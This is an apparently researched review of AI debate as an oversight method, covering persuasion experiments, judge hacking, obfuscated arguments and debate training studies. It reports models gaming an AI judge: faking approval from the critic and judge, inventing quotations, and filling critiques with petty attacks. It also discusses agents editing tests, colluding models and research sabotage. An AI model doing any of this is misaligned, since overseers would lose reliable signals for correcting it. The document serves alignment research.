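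AI models shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, a group that included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. They wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI models wrote 294 words and answered in under a second.

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters had about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human message lengths and writing speeds, the estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

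This is good evidence that the AI's advantage depended on how much it could write in the time available, but weaker evidence that it depended on the number of claims in particular, because the restriction changed length and speed together. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that partner of lying.

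Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why more arguments might be more persuasive, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Each argument may persuade a little. A longer list may be more likely to include one that appeals to a particular listener. Or listeners may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Counting arguments is a sensible shortcut if people with weak cases run out of things to say, but it fails against a speaker who can always produce another claim.

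An advocate can also hide false claims from a judge with limited time by making more claims. Suppose three of the advocate's claims are false and the judge can check five at random. If the advocate makes 12 claims, the judge misses all three about 16% of the time. If it makes 37, the judge misses all three about 64% of the time. This works only if the extra claims are mostly true.

An opponent who knows the subject could easily spot the three false claims, unlike the flaws in an obfuscated argument, but would need enough time and space to refute them. If each debater has 300 words, and it takes ten words to state a claim and 50 to refute one, a liar can make 30 claims and the opponent can refute only six. A judge who counts the unrefuted claims will side with the liar. Recursive debate removes much of this advantage because the opponent needs to win on only one claim. The experiments with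 human judges also limited how many claims a debater could make, by capping turns at 100 words, so the results may not carry over to debates without such a limit.

These conversations were about policy opinions, which have no agreed correct answers, so the experiments measured how far people moved and not whether they ended up wrong. The effects also faded, with the AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later. Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that such set-ups are contrived and that AI persuasion in the wider world is probably still below the level of a typical professional. For debate, though, the laboratory setting is fairly realistic, because a judge has agreed to read what a model writes.

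### What a test of obfuscated arguments would need

A direct test would mix deliberately obfuscated arguments with honest ones of similar length, so that judges could not score well simply by rejecting every long argument.

None of the judging studies above did this. In the hidden-text experiments, the opponent could quote the missing passage, and in the technology debates, it knew the relevant fact. The critics of code and logic either found a concrete failure or didn't know anything was wrong.

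Such a test should also measure how reliably people judge single steps, since recursive debate ends with the judge deciding one small claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A debate may therefore end in the wrong verdict even if it reaches the flawed step.

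Good average scores on ordinary questions would not reveal the problem. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time when the opponent can show them the flaw in a dishonest argument, and 50% of the time when it cannot. If 2% of the questions in a benchmark are of the harder kind, overall accuracy is 89.2%, barely below the 90% judges would score without them. But if a dishonest debater can often create the harder kind on purpose, as Barnes and Christiano claimed, judges' accuracy on those questions matters more than their average.

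## What training on debate rewards

Developers who train a model through debate want it to tell the truth afterwards, when it answers without an opponent. This depends on three separate claims:

1. Honesty is the best strategy in the debate game.
2. Training finds that strategy.
3. The trained model is also honest outside the game.

Obfuscated arguments can undermine all three. If such an argument lets a debater earn as much reward for a false answer as for the true one, honesty is no longer the best strategy.

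Training could fail to favor honesty even under rules that make it a slightly better strategy. Suppose a model defends a false answer with a 1,024-step argument that contains one false step, and its opponent can only guess where to look. If the model uses this argument in 64 training debates, there is a 94% chance that no opponent reaches the false step, in which case training would reinforce the argument all 64 times.

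A model might also learn to tell the truth only on questions where an opponent could expose a lie. If false answers to the other questions earned as much as true ones, the model would score as well in training as one that always told the truth, so the developer could not tell the two apart from their rewards.

The training studies so far mostly measure whether debate makes answers or verdicts more accurate. None of them tests deliberately obfuscated arguments.

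### Debaters trained on hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported an early success. Two copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, debated questions about a short story, with one defending the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

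At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and training made it more likely to produce the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, while the version that had only imitated earlier transcripts won 31%. On 433 test questions, the judge was also four percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters. Training a single consultant to persuade the judge produced no such improvement.

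Trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training, while consultants came to repeat the same quotations. The debaters that did best with the training judge also did best with a different judge, GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, probably because they had learned to exploit quirks of the training judge.

But rebuttals contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. One-round debates, in which nobody could reply, worked as well as two-round debates. Most of the benefit therefore came from hearing both sides. This helps against one-sided evidence, but the result does not show that debaters can expose a hidden flaw. Arnesen and colleagues accepted that stronger models might still learn to use obfuscated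 arguments.

Because the researchers assigned the answers, the study also could not show whether training on debate leads a model to choose true ones.

### Debates about mathematics at Google DeepMind

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the debater choose its own answer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge, rather than a person, scores the model's answers. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task better, and judge hacking means doing this by exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

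The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In the debates, Alice writes a solution and Bob writes a critique. Both are the same model with different instructions, and each can reason privately before writing. The judge then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. The researchers compared this with two other ways to reward Alice:

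| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads her solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads her solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Training on debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). The gain is small, and the estimate is based on four debate runs, three judge-only runs and a single answer-key run. The researchers put the probability that debate's peak was higher than the judge-only peak at 99.87%, but acknowledged that this is too high because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

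The results after the peak matter more, because a developer with no answer key would not know when to stop training. With the judge alone, Alice's accuracy fell while her reward kept rising, whereas with debate her accuracy levelled off near its peak, which makes debate much safer for that developer to use.

One problem shows how Alice fooled the judge. A boss puts nine letters, in order, on top of a secretary's pile at various times during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? Alice noted that any of letters 1 to 7 might remain and assumed that the secretary types letter 9 first, which gives 2^7 = 128 orders. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss might deliver it late in the afternoon. Allowing for both possibilities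 gives 704 orders.

Alice's solution also included approving comments in the names of Bob and the judge, such as "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws", although this version of the training had no Bob. The judge accepted the answer. Such impersonations became common in judge-only training, appearing in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

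Alice did not develop these habits when a critic was present, although she still took shortcuts. In one debate, she had to minimise an expression and gave an answer of about 15.86, when the true minimum is about 15.97. Bob pointed out that her answer required an equation to have three positive solutions when it had only one, and the judge ruled against her. The error was subtle, but Bob could locate it and explain it in a few sentences.

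The researchers also instructed Alice to give a convincing wrong answer. At first she did, sometimes clumsily, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training soon taught her to ignore the instruction, and she reached about the same accuracy as before. The reward could therefore override an instruction to mislead, but the experiment did not test obfuscation, because the researchers told Alice to solve the problem correctly and then plan where to put a single error. She would know where the flaw was, whereas in an obfuscated argument neither debater knows.

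### Why the critic had a word limit

Judge hacking continued after Bob joined the game. In early runs without a limit on what he could show the judge, his critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate. The judge tended to favour long critiques whether or not they were right. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper.

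The collapse makes sense because Alice learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. If the judge accepts 80% of her right answers and 30% of her wrong ones, solving the problem gains her half a point on average. If Bob can persuade the judge to reject 98% of her answers, right or wrong, solving the problem gains her almost nothing.

The team therefore limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducted points when he went over. He could still reason privately at any length. The limit protected the judge and kept the game balanced, but it could also stop Bob from exposing a subtle error that takes, say, 400 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think training on debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

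Bob also has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for any critique. Some versions of his instructions told him to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions. He often did this early in training, but his reward depended only on Alice losing, and this overrode the instructions. By the end he rarely conceded, and he raised petty objections, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

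### Why only the opening answer has to be honest

Brown-Cohen and Kenton do not require Bob to be honest. They compare him to a highly motivated lawyer who argues one side whatever the truth is. Bob may lie, as long as his attacks make giving a correct and well-supported first answer the best way for Alice to win. After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer and discards the critique and any rebuttal.

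In the 2018 proposal, both debaters state answers, and telling the truth should be the best strategy for each. Here, debate is instead supposed to make one role honest by rewarding another for attacking it.

One model plays both roles with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Half of the training examples reward it for a convincing solution and half for a convincing attack, true or false. Kenton and colleagues note that the roles may interfere with each other's learning and that separate weights would need twice the memory. They did not measure whether the model became more or less honest in other settings. If a user asks it to review somebody's work, it might behave more like Bob, who attacks solutions, than like Alice, who proposes them.

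Brown-Cohen and Kenton nevertheless expect debate to improve models' behaviour outside the game, because it can keep training from rewarding misconduct. For example, a coding agent might discover that it can pass its tests by editing them. If the judge rewards this often enough, the agent might learn a general habit of ignoring what users want. A critic that reports the edited tests would keep the agent from learning this. They also say that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win. Models that were already misaligned could collude, so the method has to start with models that aren't misaligned.

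Even for Alice, the mathematics experiment measured correctness, not honesty. She could reach the right number by bad reasoning, or sincerely believe a wrong answer. The judge also had to decide whether her final answer was right, so finding a flaw in her reasoning was not enough. The judge might have to solve the problem itself, which removes part of the advantage debate is meant to provide.

### Extra rounds and stronger critics

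Training can also upset the balance between the players while improving accuracy. A research update from July 2026, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, used reinforcement learning on debates about easier mathematics problems. The model writing the solutions became more accurate, but its critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and a weak judge rejected more and more correct ones. In longer debates, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the last statement, when the other side could no longer reply.

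Accuracy could still rise because the judge remained somewhat more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one. A judge that accepts 20% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones rejects most correct work but still rewards being right. Rising accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the judge's verdicts are reliable.

Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in those experiments could already solve most of the problems before training. The researchers had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), perhaps to leave room for improvement. The DeepMind team used harder problems, a more capable model, and a word limit for the critic. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference prevented the worst of the judge hacking.

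Letting Alice reply to Bob's critique helped when the DeepMind team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its explanation to fewer than 50 words. The judge's verdicts were most reliable when Alice could reply, less reliable with only Bob's critique, and least reliable with no debate. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. Even so, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice replied with capital letters and accusations.

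In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied the effect of extra debate rounds. Instead of training a model, it used best-of-N selection, which means generating N answers and keeping the one that scores highest. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model scored the results. The researchers could then vary how strongly they selected among the solutions, critiques or rebuttals and measure how often the selected solution was right.

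Deeper debate resisted judge hacking on some tasks but not all. On coding problems, selecting the solution the judge liked best raised the chance of winning but lowered accuracy. Adding a critique reversed this fall, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. On Lean proofs, the critique helped but the rebuttal did harm.

Selecting stronger critiques made no clear difference overall, and an ordinary prompted critic seemed to provide most of the benefit. In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, however, critics that did not learn alongside Alice gave results no better than the judge alone. The studies may not conflict. Best-of-N only selects among outputs the model already produces, whereas long training can teach the model a trick that works across many questions. An untrained critic might be good enough when Alice is only mildly optimized,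 but too weak when she has trained for thousands of debates to beat it. The main best-of-N results also cover just 28 questions, so they could have missed a small benefit from better critics.

One of Arcadia's winning critiques challenged a program that used a formula for the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The critic tested a star with two arms, each one step long, and said that the correct average was 4 but the formula gave 6. The judge gave the program no chance of being right. The critic was right that the formula fails, but its calculation was wrong. The correct average is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach the first end and four more, on average, to reach the other. A judge who rewards such critiques is rewarding something other than accuracy, even if every verdict is right.

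### Judge hacking and obfuscation

Judge hacking and obfuscation can both convince a judge of something false, but they have different causes. We can separate them by imagining a judge who never makes a mistake about any step it checks.

This judge would rule against Alice in the problem about the letters if it checked her assumption that the secretary types letter 9 first, because the assumption is unjustified. It would not be swayed by capital letters, imaginary approval from Bob or the length of a critique. But it could still wrongly accept the conclusion of the argument with one false step among 1,024, even if it correctly judged every step it checked, because nobody pointed out the false step.

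Better judges, word limits and instructions to ignore rhetoric can reduce judge hacking, but countering obfuscation requires either arguments that do not depend on one hidden step or a critic that can find that step.

A fall in the judge's accuracy during training could come from either cause. To find out which, researchers could take winning arguments with false conclusions, locate the flawed steps using an answer key or outside experts, and show each step to the judge on its own. The judge is the problem if it accepts the false step. If it rejects the step, the debate failed to bring the step to its attention, and researchers would still need to determine whether the critic could have found it with reasonable effort.

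One DeepMind experiment comes close to this question. Kenton and colleagues stopped training Alice and used the answer key to train Bob against her solutions. Bob learned to classify her answers as right or wrong fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy. Bob may also have sometimes classified a wrong answer correctly without being able to say where the reasoning failed. The researchers did not analyse the transcripts in detail, so the result does not distinguish between these explanations.

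### Training prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate is meant to remove the advantage of obfuscation by having the estimator state probabilities instead of finding the flaw. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play a version of it. The prover and estimator both started as Llama 3.2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that Arnesen and colleagues also used, and larger models decided whether the subclaims were true.

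The training did not work. The estimator's probabilities remained erratic, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50%. An eight-billion-parameter version did no better over 120 rounds of training.

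Guan and Hou conclude that the agents settled into degenerate strategies and that the failure reflects a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what the agents can learn through training. Their measurements support a weaker conclusion. The prover behaved almost the same as the original model, so it had not learned a dishonest strategy or any other. In the main run, the estimator learned in each of up to 100 rounds but the prover learned only in every fifth, so it had at most 20 updates. A penalty for departing from the original model further limited how much the prover could change.

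Model size matters a great deal here. A prover has to invent subclaims that together settle the main claim, and these models could not do so reliably even before any contest began. The failure of the eight-billion-parameter version is some evidence, but Guan and Hou describe how much computing power even that short run needed, and they cannot rule out that a much stronger model would learn.

The reading task is also a poor test of the theory. Many questions about a story can be answered from one or two passages, so debaters have little reason to build a deep tree of subclaims. The estimator could read the passage, and nobody planted flaws that were hard to find. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they did not measure obfuscation and that they kept the debates shallow.

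The rewards also differed from those in the theory, where the estimator learns by limiting the prover's winnings and the judge decides only the last subclaim. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator directly on the larger models' verdicts about the subclaims, using the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). An estimator that always answers 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. This training gave the estimator more help than the theory assumes, so its failure is discouraging for models of this size. But the training also replaced the contest between two opposed players with ordinary supervised learning. The study shows that a guarantee about an equilibrium does not make the equilibrium easy to learn, but it provides little evidence about whether prover-estimator debate would reward honesty in capable models.

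It is hard to show that training has reached an equilibrium, even when training goes well. Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved consistently for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%. After that, the matches showed no clear sign of the cycling that Irving and colleagues had worried about. This suggests that the players had stopped finding better strategies, though better ones may still have existed.

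### A safety case that needs the honest side to win

Buhl and colleagues sketched how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI system is safe. The system they imagined does AI research inside the company that built it and could sabotage the work, for example by faking results. One copy answers researchers' questions and cannot run code. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a report and is then reset. Its tasks would take a person one to three working weeks.

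The developer chooses a setting where a few bad decisions do little damage, and keeps training the system during use. If the training objective is perfect, there is a known upper bound on the system's total loss compared with an aligned system. The bound grows with the damage one decision can do, the delay before retraining and the square root of the number of decisions, so a hundred times as many decisions would raise it only tenfold.

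Obfuscated arguments would break the central step of this reasoning, where the developer has to show that a system that plays the debate game well makes few errors. If a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument to force at least a draw, a system can play well and still give false answers. Continued training would not correct these answers, because debate would keep rewarding them. The losses could then grow in proportion to the number of decisions.

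The sketch therefore assumes a debate protocol in which obfuscated arguments lose. Buhl and colleagues had in mind prover-estimator debate, which was unpublished at the time. They also assume that human judgments, or simulations of them, reward correct answers reliably enough. Judge hacking would violate that assumption even if the protocol handled obfuscation perfectly.

They also acknowledge that the protocol requires stable arguments, but do not consider this a direct threat to safety. If a question has no stable argument, they say, the protocol returns no answer, which makes it less useful but not wrong. This is true only if the developer withholds the system's answer. The trained model will still answer when asked, and debate has given the developer little reason to trust that answer. If many research tasks lack stable arguments, the developer must either do without the system's help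 on them or rely on something other than debate.

Buhl and colleagues also want evidence that the system did not hold back its best arguments during training. One of their proposals is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward does not fall much, this is some evidence that she had not been holding back. But her reward would also stay high if she were using obfuscated arguments, since their flaws would be intractable for Bob to find even with more training. This test could not replace a protocol that deals with obfuscation.

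Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more generally to how such sketches use the term "safety case", which they borrow from other industries. It argues that engineers in those industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to reduce particular hazards, while AI researchers tend to use them to justify a system after building it. For the research agent, following the older practice would mean asking early which false results could do serious harm, and whether an opponent could expose them.
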